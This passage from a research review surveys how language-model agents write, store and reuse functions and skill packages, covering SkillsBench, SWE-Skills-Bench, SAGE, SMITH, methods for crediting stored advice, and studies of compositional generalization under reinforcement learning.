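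Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also count reuse separately for tasks that the agent completed and tasks that it failed. With the simplest way of writing functions, 18 reuses occurred in completed tasks and 36 in failed ones. The ratio was the same, 9 to 18, for an agent that wrote no functions and had only those provided at the start. The failures therefore can't all be due to bad functions, as some of the tasks were too hard for the model. But a reuse rate should still be reported with a measure of correctness, because most of the reuse occurred in failed tasks.

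### Skill packages written by people and by models

Many agents now reuse written instructions more than code. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skill packages by April 2026. Of the downloadable ones, 60% consisted of a single instruction file.

The latest version of the benchmark tests 18 combinations of a model and a harness on 87 tasks. Each combination attempts every task three times without packages and three times with packages that people selected for the task. The packages raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The largest gains came on tasks that depended on a particular procedure the models didn't use on their own. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from measurements of river flow. Without a package, they improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9%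 of the time. With a package that named the probability distribution US government hydrologists use and explained how to fit it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

The average comes from favourable conditions. Li and colleagues chose packages from the top quarter by their own quality score, and accepted only tasks that packages made significantly easier. They also had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length. The result shows that good instructions can help a great deal when someone has matched them to a suitable task, but it doesn't predict the effect of installing a typical package.

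Li and colleagues also tested packages that the models wrote for themselves, in three combinations. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Agent | No package | Package written by the model | Package selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written packages than with no package. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the average loss was only 1.3 points, over five combinations and 84 tasks. The models, some of the tasks and what was being tested changed between versions. In the earlier test, an agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task itself with its own reasoning still in view, so the result shows whether writing notes first helps an agent. In the later test, one session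 wrote the package under instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh session received only the package. This tests whether the notes help another agent that has to find and understand them. Both tests used the notes on the task they were written for, so neither shows whether they help with a different task.

Li and colleagues read a sample of the runs to find out why the self-written packages failed. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the agent never opened or mentioned the package. With Claude Code, the session that wrote the package and the session that solved the task shared one trial, and writing the package could use up time meant for the task. On one task, the first session produced a correct file while preparing its package but saved it only in a temporary folder, and the trial ended before the second session delivered anything.

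Other packages passed on mistakes. One labelled the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script with the conversion built in. The second session ran the script without checking it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes this example weaker. In the clearest success, the package listed the exact faults in the program that the next session had to repair, so it was closer to an answer key than to a reusable method.

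These findings leave part of the loss unexplained. An agent can't be misled by a package it never opens, yet Codex and Gemini CLI lost more than 11 points. Some runs were missing and seem to have counted as failures, but that could explain at most 1 point of Codex's loss and 3 points of Gemini CLI's. Other differences between the two sets of runs may have contributed. It is safest to conclude that self-written packages did not help, since the evidence that their content does harm is weaker.

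### When a package makes results worse

In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with the selected packages. SkillsBench compared runs and found packages that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a simpler approach that already worked, or required software that the agent couldn't debug. Some of the 13 declines are probably due to chance, because each task had only 54 runs per condition. The largest drop, 7.4 points, corresponds to four runs, and the 1.9-point drop on several tasks corresponds to one.

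*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of individual packages for software engineering. A model wrote ten programming tasks for each of 98 public packages, based on the package's stated purpose. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task with and without the package. Attempts passed an average of 76.6% of checks without the package and 76.9% with it. In 69% of the pairs of attempts, the two results were identical.

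Han and colleagues classify four packages as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no significant effect. They tested each of the 98 at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce about five significant results on average. Six significant results are therefore not strong evidence that any particular package matters. The best case is a package on the configuration library Viper, which raised the average from 59.6% to 77.3% and helped in all four combinations. The tasks expected programs to use Viper, and without the package half the attempts used custom configuration code instead.

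The most harmful package, on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered the average by 17.0 points. In the failed attempts the researchers examined, agents followed a package's template even when it contradicted the task, for instance by putting required files in a different place. Detailed examples in general carry this risk, since the detail makes a procedure easy to follow even where it doesn't apply. In SkillsBench, packages with short or medium-length instructions raised success by 19 to 21.5 points, while the longest raised it by only 0.7, though that group has just five tasks.

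Packages raised scores by 16.6 points in SkillsBench but only 0.3 in SWE-Skills-Bench, mostly because of what the models already knew. On the programming tasks in SWE-Skills-Bench, agents without packages passed three quarters of the checks, and the packages largely repeated common practice. In SkillsBench, agents without packages failed two thirds of the time, often because they lacked a specialised procedure. Software engineering also had the smallest gain of any field in the February version of SkillsBench, at 4.5 points.

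Effects also varied with the harness, the software around the model. With Kimi-K2.6, 40 of the 98 packages helped in one harness and hurt in the other. Many of these effects are close to zero, so chance could easily change whether a package appears to help or hurt, but a package that helps in one setting still needs testing in another.

Both benchmarks also skip a step that matters in practice, in which an agent reads short descriptions of many installed packages and decides which, if any, to open. Han and colleagues loaded the package explicitly at the start of each task, and people chose the packages in the main SkillsBench comparison. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes to measure this step by comparing no package, a hand-picked package and free choice from an installed library, each with the agent's memory of earlier work switched on and off. The difference between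 the hand-picked package and free choice would show how much of the benefit is lost when the agent chooses for itself. The comparison varies memory because notes from an earlier success can help in the same way as a package. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has four tasks so far and no results.

### Whether correction over many tasks would help

Most of these tests evaluate a function or package soon after a model has written it, so they could understate what a library would be worth after hundreds of tasks. People build good libraries gradually, by repairing functions that fail in use and deleting those nobody calls. In SkillsBench, the models had no chance to revise a package after seeing how it performed, and the libraries in EvolveTool-Bench lasted for only 11 tasks.

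UCT and KTCE were both more accurate when they kept revising their libraries. *Beyond Static Tools* also tested whether functions from one field help in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 53.5% of the chemistry problems without tools, 56.1% with a fixed library from materials science, and 59.5% when the library could also change during the chemistry problems. In physics, it scored 53.5%, 58.5% and 61.8% under the same three conditions. None of these comparisons holds the amount of computation equal, so some of the gain may come from extra computation, as with LEGO-Prover.

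LEGO-Prover is also the main counterexample to the reply. Its evolver revised lemmas throughout a run with up to 100 attempts per problem, and Isabelle guaranteed that every stored lemma was correct, but the stored lemmas were almost never reused. The evolver had no reliable signal for whether a lemma had helped with a second problem. Correction over many tasks seems likely to produce reusable functions only if the feedback includes their results on later problems and those problems have enough in common.

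A direct test would let an agent build and correct a library on a large set of related problems, then freeze the library and measure the agent's accuracy on new problems of the same kind. The baseline would be an agent with no library but the same total computation, including what the first agent used to build and correct its library. If the library is good, its advantage should grow with the number of new problems, because the computation used to build it stays fixed.

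## Training one model to write functions and to use them

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a one-off program for the remainder problem the same reward as the function `smallest`, because both return 23. The function is more useful only when a similar problem comes up, and by then training has already scored the attempt that produced it. A function can also take more tokens to write and go wrong in more ways, so a reward based on one answer may teach a model to stop writing functions. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem, because a later success has to raise the reward for the earlier step that made it possible.

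A training method can make a function written during one task available in a second task, and reward the attempt that produced it if the function is useful there. It can also test the function immediately on questions the model didn't see while writing it.

### Rewarding reuse in a chain of two tasks

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a method that trains a model on pairs of similar tasks. The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that an agent controls by writing Python. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each containing three tasks with nearly the same instructions. In one scenario, the first task is to text the user's parents and siblings who don't have an account with the payment app Venmo, and the next is to text the siblings and roommates who don't have one.

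The model starts the first task with an empty library. As it works, it writes functions such as `phone_login` and calls them straight away, and those that run without an error go into the library. It can then call them in the second task. The rewards for the two tasks are

R₁ = r₁ + s₁ × s₂ × u

R₂ = r₂ + s₂ × u

Here r₁ and r₂ are the completion scores of the two tasks, from 0 to 1, and s₁ and s₂ are each 1 if the corresponding task is fully solved and 0 otherwise. The variable u is 1 if the model uses a function in the second task that it wrote in the first, and 0 otherwise.

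| First task | Second task | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| solved | solved with a function from the first | 2 | 2 |
| solved | solved without one | 1 | 1 |
| solved | failed with a function from the first | 1 | below 1 |
| failed | solved with a function from the first | below 1 | 2 |

SAGE then compares chains as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model attempts a chain four times and solves both tasks every time, but reuses a function in only two attempts. The rewards for the first task are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Without the bonus, all four rewards would be 1 and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

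This solves the timing problem, but the credit is imprecise. Every token the model wrote in the first task gets the same advantage, including those that had nothing to do with the reused function. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the function helped. A model that would have solved the second task anyway still earns the bonus if it calls a stored function. The prompt forbids functions that only pass on the result of a single app command, but the reward doesn't enforce this rule.

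### What the library contributed

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could not use a library well from prompting alone. It completed 30.7% of the test tasks with its stored functions and 34.7% when the library stayed empty. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet before starting reinforcement learning. The table gives results on AppWorld's standard test set, where a scenario counts as complete only if the agent completes all three of its tasks:

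| Training | Library in the test | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no | 69.2 | 51.8 | 3,613 |
| Imitation of Claude | yes | 55.2 | 41.7 | 1,340 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | no | 66.1 | 51.2 | 1,284 |
| Imitation, then SAGE | no | 71.4 | 54.8 | 1,937 |
| Imitation, then SAGE | yes | 72.0 | 60.7 | 1,475 |

SAGE used 59% fewer tokens than plain GRPO, but imitation explains this difference, since the model that imitated Claude and then trained with GRPO used even fewer. Within SAGE, though, using the library cut average token use by 24%. In the Venmo scenario, the trained model needed more than a dozen steps for the first task but only five for the second, and each of those five steps called a stored function.

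The SAGE model completed more scenarios with its library than without it, but barely more tasks. The test set has 168 tasks, grouped into 56 scenarios of three. With the library, the model completed about 121 tasks and 34 scenarios. Without it, the same model completed about 120 tasks and 31 scenarios. The library therefore mainly made the model's successes fall more often within the same scenarios. Reuse would be expected to have this effect, because a function that works for one task tends to work for the other two in its scenario, and a faulty one can cause all three to fail. This consistency is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than solving more tasks.

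SAGE's bonus for reusing functions seems to have helped. Without it, a model trained on the same chains completed 69.8% of tasks and 55.4% of scenarios. With a bonus for solving both tasks, whether or not the model reused anything, the figures were 67.9% and 56.6%. SAGE's bonus mainly made the model use stored functions more often. When the model did use one, its chance of success was about the same under all three rewards.

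Chains of three tasks lowered scenario completion to 54.8%, even though longer chains should give a better picture of a function's value. The researchers suggest that the model writes most of its useful functions in the first task, so the later tasks mostly reward calling them. They also point out that GRPO normally compares attempts with the same starting point. In a chain, each attempt at a later task starts with a different library, so an attempt can score above average because its library was better.

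The main results assume ideal retrieval, in which the system uses AppWorld's labels to offer the model only functions from the same scenario. Matching the wording of the instructions, without the labels, worked almost as well because tasks in a scenario share much of their wording. The model then completed 72.0% of tasks and 60.1% of scenarios. When the system instead searched for functions that fitted the instructions, the figures fell to 66.3% and 56.0%. This search is closer to how an agent would use a large library of varied functions, and it led to fewer completed tasks than GRPO with no library.

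The examples from Claude matter too. The best version without them completed 68.3% of tasks and 55.3% of scenarios. On AppWorld's harder test set, which includes apps that don't appear in training, the full method completed 50.1% of tasks, compared with 40.7% for plain GRPO, and 32.4% of scenarios, compared with 26.9%. Its lead was larger for tasks than on the easier test set, but smaller for scenarios. The researchers did not report how much of either lead remained without the library.

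### Testing functions on harder questions

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, published in August 2026, describes SMITH, which tests a function right after the model writes it instead of waiting for a later task. Half of the training consists of build tasks, in which the model is given four solved questions of the same kind and writes a Python function with an interface description. An evaluator, a recent copy of the model, then tries to answer up to 16 other questions with the function. It gets the interface description but not the code, and an answer counts only if it comes from a successful call. The share of correct answers is part of the reward for writing the function.

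The test questions are also harder than the examples. For greatest common divisors, the examples have two numbers of up to 500, while the test questions have three or four numbers of up to 5,000. A function that accepts only two numbers would fit every example but fail the test. For polynomial equations, the highest power is 1 or 2 in the examples and 3 to 5 in the test questions, so functions that can solve only quadratic equations fail. This check is much stricter than the ones in LATM and CRAFT, which tried each function on the original problem or on similar ones.

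However, harder questions reveal only the faults that appear as problems get larger. For example, the modular version of `smallest` fails when two moduli share a factor. If the harder questions had more and larger moduli, but no two moduli shared a factor, the function would still pass.

The other half of training consists of use tasks, in which the model gets a new question and three interface descriptions, one for a stored function of the right kind and two for unrelated functions. It has to choose one and call it correctly. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.76 after one turn but only 0.6 after five, which discourages long sequences of calls. These tasks train the model to call functions, but they don't send any reward back to the attempt that wrote the stored function. Writing and calling still affect each other because they share weights and the evaluator improves as the model does.

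SMITH gives three separate kinds of reward:

- For execution, a build attempt earns the share of test questions answered correctly, plus 0.5 if the code and the interface description match.
- For quality, a judge model reads the code and the description and gives a score of up to 1, or −0.5 if the code has a syntax error.
- For use, the model earns the reward for a correct answer described above.

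The aim is to distinguish bad descriptions, bad code and bad calls. But the training prompt leaves the model little freedom to design an interface. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt requires every function to be named `solve` and to take a single parameter, `question`. This conflicts with the same prompt's requirement for separate typed parameters and with the judge's instructions to give low marks to a single text input. For the remainder problem, such a function would have to extract the remainders and moduli from the question's wording. The caller would then do little more than pick the right function and copy the question into the call.

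### How SMITH compares with other methods

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 13 families of problems from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates questions with checkable answers. They also tested it on ten families that it had not trained on, including remainder problems. "Unseen" here applies to the training. In the test, the model still saw four solved questions from each family and wrote a new function for it. All methods in the table use a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

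| Method | Seen families (%) | Unseen families (%) | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 58.0 | 55.7 | 3,206 |
| LATM | 77.6 | 58.3 | 174 |
| CRAFT | 74.1 | 76.5 | 418 |
| ReTool, distilled | 92.2 | 63.2 | 633 |
| LATM, distilled from GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 65.8 | 207 |
| SMITH | 85.2 | 79.9 | 100 |

The clearest comparison is with LATM, which also has the model write a function from examples and then call it. Training raised accuracy by 7.6 points on seen families and 21.6 points on unseen ones, so the model got better at writing and calling functions for new kinds of problems. Imitating GPT-4.1's functions helped much less on unseen families.

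The table can't show whether training a model to write and use functions works better than training it to reason in words. The chain-of-thought model wasn't trained on these problems, and the paper doesn't include a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve the same 13 families in words. Such training can have large effects, as it did in the controller study described earlier, partly because it teaches a model the answer format. A fair test would train one copy of Qwen3-4B with SMITH and another to reason in words, using the same questions and amount of computation.

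The comparison with ReTool has a similar weakness. The paper attributes ReTool's 29-point drop on unseen families to overfitting, but this version of ReTool learned from a general set of solutions by a 32B model, not from the 13 families, so neither group was "seen" in its training. The first 13 families may suit short programs better, since they include counting bits, converting between bases and finding common divisors. This version also went through only ReTool's imitation stage, without the reinforcement learning that followed in the original study, and got no solved examples in the test.

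SMITH's lead over CRAFT on unseen families of problems is 3.4 points, and SMITH's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over repeated evaluations. The average gives equal weight to five groups of problems, and CRAFT scored higher in three of them, including games, where it led by 89.5% to 63.7%. SMITH's overall lead depends on logic problems, where it scored 74.2% and CRAFT scored 27.4%. CRAFT needs no training, so a user with varied problems might reasonably choose it, though SMITH wrote only about a quarter as many tokens per question.

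The researchers also applied SMITH to two larger models. Qwen3-8B improved from 72.2% to 81.7% on unseen families, and Granite-3.3-8B, a weaker model from another developer, improved from 22.0% to 28.5%. Training also helped the models call functions written by other people. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls, Qwen3-8B rose from 43.3% to 55.8% and Qwen3-4B from 45.1% to 48.6%. All this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each tool is a single function, and the models never wrote several functions at once during training, so the researchers didn't test whether a model can learn to build a set of functions that work together.

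### Giving the functions to other models

Functions are more useful if other models can call them too. To test this, the researchers gave functions from the trained 4B SMITH model to LFM2.5-350M, a model less than a tenth of its size. On unseen families, LFM2.5-350M scored 11.6% without functions, 23.4% with functions from the untrained 4B model and 42.9% with functions from the SMITH model. It scored 41.5% with functions from the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is much larger than the SMITH model.

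The trained 4B model's functions also helped a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Using them instead of its own functions raised the larger model's score from 71.9% to 74.5% on unseen families and from 78.1% to 84.6% on seen families.

These results show that the code works without the model that wrote it, but they are weaker evidence that the interfaces are clear. Even a very small model can call the functions if each one takes the whole question as text. This design also relies on Reasoning Gym's questions following fixed patterns, because a function that extracts numbers from one wording may fail on another. Testing the functions on reworded questions would show how much this matters.

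The 30B model improved most on TabMWP-Hard, a version of the table questions with up to thousands of rows and several irrelevant columns. It scored 0.7% with its own function and 38.8% with the 4B model's. But each model gets only one attempt to write a single function for all the questions, so one bad function can produce a score near zero. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how often each model writes a good one.

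### Whether the writer and the user should be the same model

SMITH's central claim is that one model should learn both skills. The researchers tested it by changing parts of the training for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Seen families (%) | Unseen families (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only, tested by a 30B model | 77.4 | 59.4 |
| Writing only, tested by a 4B model | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| Separate writer and user | 76.4 | 58.9 |
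| Both skills, evaluator never updated | 80.3 | 66.9 |
| Both skills, no quality judge | 82.6 | 67.8 |
| Both skills, one test question per function | 78.6 | 73.9 |
| Full SMITH | 86.6 | 78.3 |

The separate writer and user scored almost 20 points below full SMITH on unseen families. The paper also compares their 58.9% with the 68.8% for writing only and concludes that joint training caused the gain. However, the separate writer had trained with a 30B model as its tester, so the matching writing-only score is 59.4%, and adding a trained user changed almost nothing. The writer had learned to write for a 30B caller and then had to work with a 4B one, which may explain its low score. To isolate the effect of joint training, the researchers would need to pair a trained user with the writer that scored 68.8%.

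The quality judge seems to matter at least as much. Without it, the model trained on both skills scored 67.8%, slightly below the model trained only to write for a 4B caller. The full method uses Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, which is larger than the model in training. The choice of judge also affects what the model learns. When Qwen3-8B judged its own functions instead, its score on unseen families rose from 81.7% to 85.9%, but its score on GQA, a set of questions about images, fell from 28.7% to 16.3%.

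An earlier version of SMITH also shows how a judge can mislead training. Between training steps five and seven, the share of the model's functions that failed the basic format checks rose from 2.6% to 28.6%. The model had begun to write code with many helper functions, and its interface description often named a function that didn't exist. Accuracy on the test questions fell from 66% to 33%.

The paper attributes the problem to the judge, which gave half marks to such functions when the format check gave zero. But it also states that attempts that failed the check ended before reaching the judge. If so, the half marks could not have affected the model. The paper also suggests, more plausibly, that the judge had rewarded code split into several well-named parts, and that the model extended this style until the names no longer matched. The researchers changed the judge's instructions and had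 it give zero whenever the named function was missing.

### Measuring whether a stored item helped

Most work since SAGE has stored short pieces of written advice instead of functions, though the papers call both "skills". Written advice raises the same credit problem, and several methods still avoid part of it. *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to create and reuse executable tools, and compares all the steps that involve the same tool. This assigns credit more precisely than one score for a whole attempt. But the separate reward for creating a tool requires only that the tool meet the registration format, so the model can earn it with a useless tool.

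Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, train one model to choose advice, follow it and write new advice after each attempt. They note that a new piece of advice should ideally earn reward for improving later tasks, but that those results don't exist yet at training time. Their substitute is

reward for writing = r − U

where r is 1 if the current attempt succeeded and 0 if not, and U is the best running success rate among the stored pieces of advice retrieved for the task. If U is 0.8, a success earns +0.2 and a failure −0.8. The model can compute this value before it writes a single word of the advice, so a helpful summary and an empty one earn the same after the same attempt. The method did well on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with 97.5% success compared with 77.6% for GRPO. That result supports the system as a whole, but not this reward as a measure of useful advice.

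Other methods base the reward on later tasks. *SkillOS* (2026) trains a model to edit a library and rewards it for the average success on the remaining tasks in a group, which extends SAGE's idea to longer chains. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate writer to advise a fixed worker and scores the advice by the worker's behaviour on a different question from the same family. *EASE* (2026) credits an edit only if it affects what the system retrieves for a later task and the agent then behaves differently from how it would without the advice. The new behaviour could still be worse, and the paper describes this credit as approximate.

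A more direct method is to withhold the advice at random. GRPO already makes several attempts at each task, so the system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) randomly chooses which attempts receive each retrieved piece of advice. If three of the four attempts with a piece of advice succeed, and only one of the four without it does, the estimated benefit is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. Both groups face the same task with the same model, so a hard task doesn't make good advice look bad. Randomizing each piece separately also prevents useless advice from being credited for the effect of useful advice retrieved with it.

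One comparison of eight attempts is very noisy, so the system averages many of them and gives older ones less weight as the model changes. It then deletes advice that appears harmful and retires advice the model no longer needs. Zhu and colleagues leave out a bonus for using advice because it could teach the model to rely on the library instead of completing the task. SAGE shows little sign of this problem, since its model still completed 71.4% of tasks with an empty library.

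Assigning credit more precisely may not change many decisions. *SkillForge* (October 2026) compared giving every retrieved skill the same reward with scoring each one individually. The two methods agreed on 269 of 290 decisions about whether to retire a skill. However, high agreement is easier to reach if both methods keep most skills, and deciding which skills to retire requires less precision than training a model to write them.

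Letting the agent decline a stored item seems to matter more. *SkillScaffold* (2026) tested this on a fixed set of tasks and candidate skills. The agent succeeded 61.8% of the time with no skill, 60.1% with a random one and 63.0% when it always received the highest-ranked one. When it received that skill only if the estimated benefit was positive, success rose to 67.6%. A different method also called *SkillForge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a short list of skill titles and lets it request the full text. Qwen3-4B completed 44.6% of AppWorld tasks this way, compared with 34.5% with no skills and 33.3% without the explicit requests.

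The methods of Zhu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use other models to write the advice, so better measurement improves the library without training the writer. *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization* (2026) compares attempts with and without each new piece of advice and uses the difference to train the model that wrote it. A model could be trained to write functions in the same way, by making a new function available in some attempts at later problems but not in others. That would correct the main weakness of SAGE's bonus, which rewards a call whether or not the function made a difference.

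## How training separates reasoning into reusable steps

A language model may also hold an operation in its weights, without any stored code, and apply it to new problems. Researchers test for this by checking whether the model can combine operations in ways it hasn't practised, an ability called compositional generalization. Suppose a model has practised reversing a string and then doubling it, and also doubling a string and then removing its vowels. If it has learned the three operations separately, it should be able to reverse a string and then remove its vowels.

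Training can't cover every combination. With 24 operations there are 13,824 possible chains of three and 331,776 chains of four.

### Why imitation can leave steps joined together

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning into skills and routing. Skills are local operations, such as substituting an expression into an equation. Routing determines which earlier results each step receives. Suppose one step reverses "abc" to get "cba" and the next doubles that to get "cbacba". A third step could receive only "cba" or both results joined. The operations would be the same in either case, but the routing would differ.

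A worked solution may not show where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose a problem leads to the equations x + 2y = 11 and x − y = 2. One solution rewrites the second equation as x = y + 2 and substitutes this into the first to find y = 3. Another subtracts the second equation from the first to get 3y = 9. If every training solution sets up two equations and then substitutes, a model can learn the whole sequence as one routine. If some solutions subtract instead, they show that setting up the equations is a separate step.

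Kong and colleagues prove that more examples of the same kind don't solve this problem. Let s be the share of valid solutions that the examples reveal, weighted by probability. The true distribution of solutions and one in which the hidden solutions don't exist produce exactly the same training data, although they differ by

2 × (1 − s)

on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over problems. If half of the valid solutions subtract and the examples only ever substitute, the difference is 1. The proof shows that the data can't settle which distribution is right. It doesn't show that a model trained on the data will fail, since a network may happen to generalize correctly.

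### When reinforcement learning can separate the steps

In reinforcement learning, the model can try sequences that the examples left out. Let e be the share of attempts that make a particular choice, such as subtracting after setting up the equations. Let Δ be the success rate of those attempts minus that of the others, and r the overall success rate. Among the correct attempts, the share that make this choice is higher than e by

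e × (1 − e) × Δ / r

If 10% of attempts use subtraction and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the rest, then the overall success rate r is 0.42 and about 14.3% of the correct attempts use subtraction. Training on the rewards therefore makes subtraction more common. This works only if the model already makes the choice some of the time and the choice improves its chances of success. In practice, the choice also has to be common enough to appear in a sample. Among 16 attempts, a choice with a probability of 10% appears at least once 81% of the time, but a choice with a probability of 0.1% appears less than 2% of the time.

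The formula follows from Bayes' rule and holds for anything that correlates with success, including a shortcut. It explains why a useful choice becomes more frequent, but not why the network would learn to treat that choice as a separate operation.

The model also has to combine separate operations in new problems. Kong and colleagues' condition for this is that training has shown every local connection at least once, which they call a local witness. The problem as a whole can still be new. Suppose it requires the model to derive x = 2y + 1 and substitute this expression into a second equation. At least one training solution must have substituted a derived expression into a later equation. Deriving expressions in some training problems and substituting numbers in others isn't enough.

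This greatly reduces the number of combinations to cover. If only neighbouring operations in a chain need to fit together, 24 operations have 576 possible connections, and 288 well-chosen chains of three could show them all. However, the theorem assumes that the model has already learned the connections correctly, so it doesn't predict how well a real model will do after seeing each one once.

### Experiments with string transformations

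To test these ideas, Kong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a task from *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan and colleagues. The task has 24 functions that transform strings, to which Kong and colleagues added ten kinds of routing. Each prompt gives a string and an expression such as f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), but not the definitions of the functions. The model therefore has to learn what each function does from training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions with three steps, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final string only. The table shows accuracy on new combinations with four steps:

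| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single operations | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on three-step combinations | 42.6 |

Both reinforcement learning runs lasted 300 training steps. Practicing combinations also made the model about as accurate on single operations as practicing them directly did, so the gap between the last two rows probably comes from passing results between steps. However, small differences in accuracy per step compound quickly. If errors at each step were independent, the three scores would correspond to about 47%, 62% and 81% accuracy per step.

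The four-step problems are both new and longer than the training problems, so the table mixes two kinds of difficulty. Another experiment controls for length by training on two- and three-step problems and testing on three-step ones. The fine-tuned model solved 83% of familiar three-step combinations and 22% of new ones. After reinforcement learning, it solved 98% and 55%. Reinforcement learning helped much more with new combinations, but a model that had fully separated the operations should do equally well on both, so the separation was incomplete.

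The researchers also withheld eight of the 24 operations from reinforcement learning, although the model had seen them during fine-tuning. Accuracy on problems that used these operations fell at every depth. Adding the operations back as single-step problems helped little with longer chains, but adding combinations that contained them recovered most of the lost accuracy. Withholding one kind of routing had a similar effect, and adding short combinations reversed it better than adding long ones.

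Leaving four operations out of the fine-tuning data also lowered accuracy on new three-step combinations. Even after reinforcement learning on all 24 operations, accuracy was 36% instead of 55%.

Finally, Kong and colleagues varied how many combinations appeared in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The amount of overlap made almost no difference on familiar combinations. On new ones, the model did best when the two stages shared no combinations and worst when fine-tuning had already covered every combination used in reinforcement learning. They recommend fine-tuning on multi-step solutions that cover every operation, then using reinforcement learning on combinations that fine-tuning left out. Part of the advantage may come from variety, because two sets that don't overlap usually contain more distinct combinations in total than two that do.

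### Whether to start with single operations or combinations

Other studies also found that practising operations separately is not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed on problems that required combining two of them.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single data-structure operations, such as inserting or deleting an item in a list, with practice on sequences of them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned little about sequences from practising single operations, but practising sequences also improved or preserved its accuracy on single operations. A small test on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard had the same result. Training on requests that needed one tool call didn't prepare the model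 well for requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both.

Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. The researchers prove that

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single operations and C measures how well the single-operation training covers the situations that arise in a longer task. C is at least the number of steps. With an error rate of 1%, a task of 30 steps could therefore fail up to 30% of the time even with ideal coverage. If the longer task leads to situations that were rare in training, the bound is higher.

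Researchers agree less about what fine-tuning should contain. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on chains of three to five arithmetic problems, using 11 numbers whose names they had shuffled. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning data had included chains of two problems, but not at all if the data had included only separate problems. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. The outcome may depend on whether the starting model gets enough combinations right by chance to earn any reward.

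Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, seem to recommend the opposite of Kong and colleagues' method. Their questions about invented people require facts from both the prompt and the model's weights. The prompt might name a magazine's new editor, while the model has to remember the editor's business partner. Fine-tuning directly on such questions gave 90.3% accuracy on familiar sequences of relations but only 18.4% on sequences with a relation missing from the training questions. Reinforcement learning then added almost nothing. When the model had instead learned to use each source separately, reinforcement learning on a small set of combined questions nearly doubled its accuracy.

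However, each separate skill in this study already involved several steps. Questions about either source required chaining two to five facts, so the model had practised combining steps before reinforcement learning began. The results are therefore compatible with Kong and colleagues' advice to fine-tune on multi-step solutions. In both studies, reinforcement learning helped most when it required combinations that the fine-tuning data didn't contain.

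Reinforcement learning can also produce new structures without a fine-tuning stage. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. They removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from training, and the 1.5B model still learned to use it. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already write such expressions but rarely did so where they solved the puzzle. This fits the requirement that a model must sometimes make a useful choice for training to reinforce it.

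Some arrangements of steps are much harder than others, even with the same operations. The 1.5B model was right 88% of the time when dividing one pair of numbers by another, but 61% of the time when dividing a single number by an expression with three numbers, perhaps because it had to commit to the division before working out the harder part. He and colleagues found the largest gap on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. Models that practised only the single operations were almost perfect on them, but their accuracy on the full tasks quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems grew, so routing was evidently harder to learn in these tasks than the operations.

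### How finely to write out the steps

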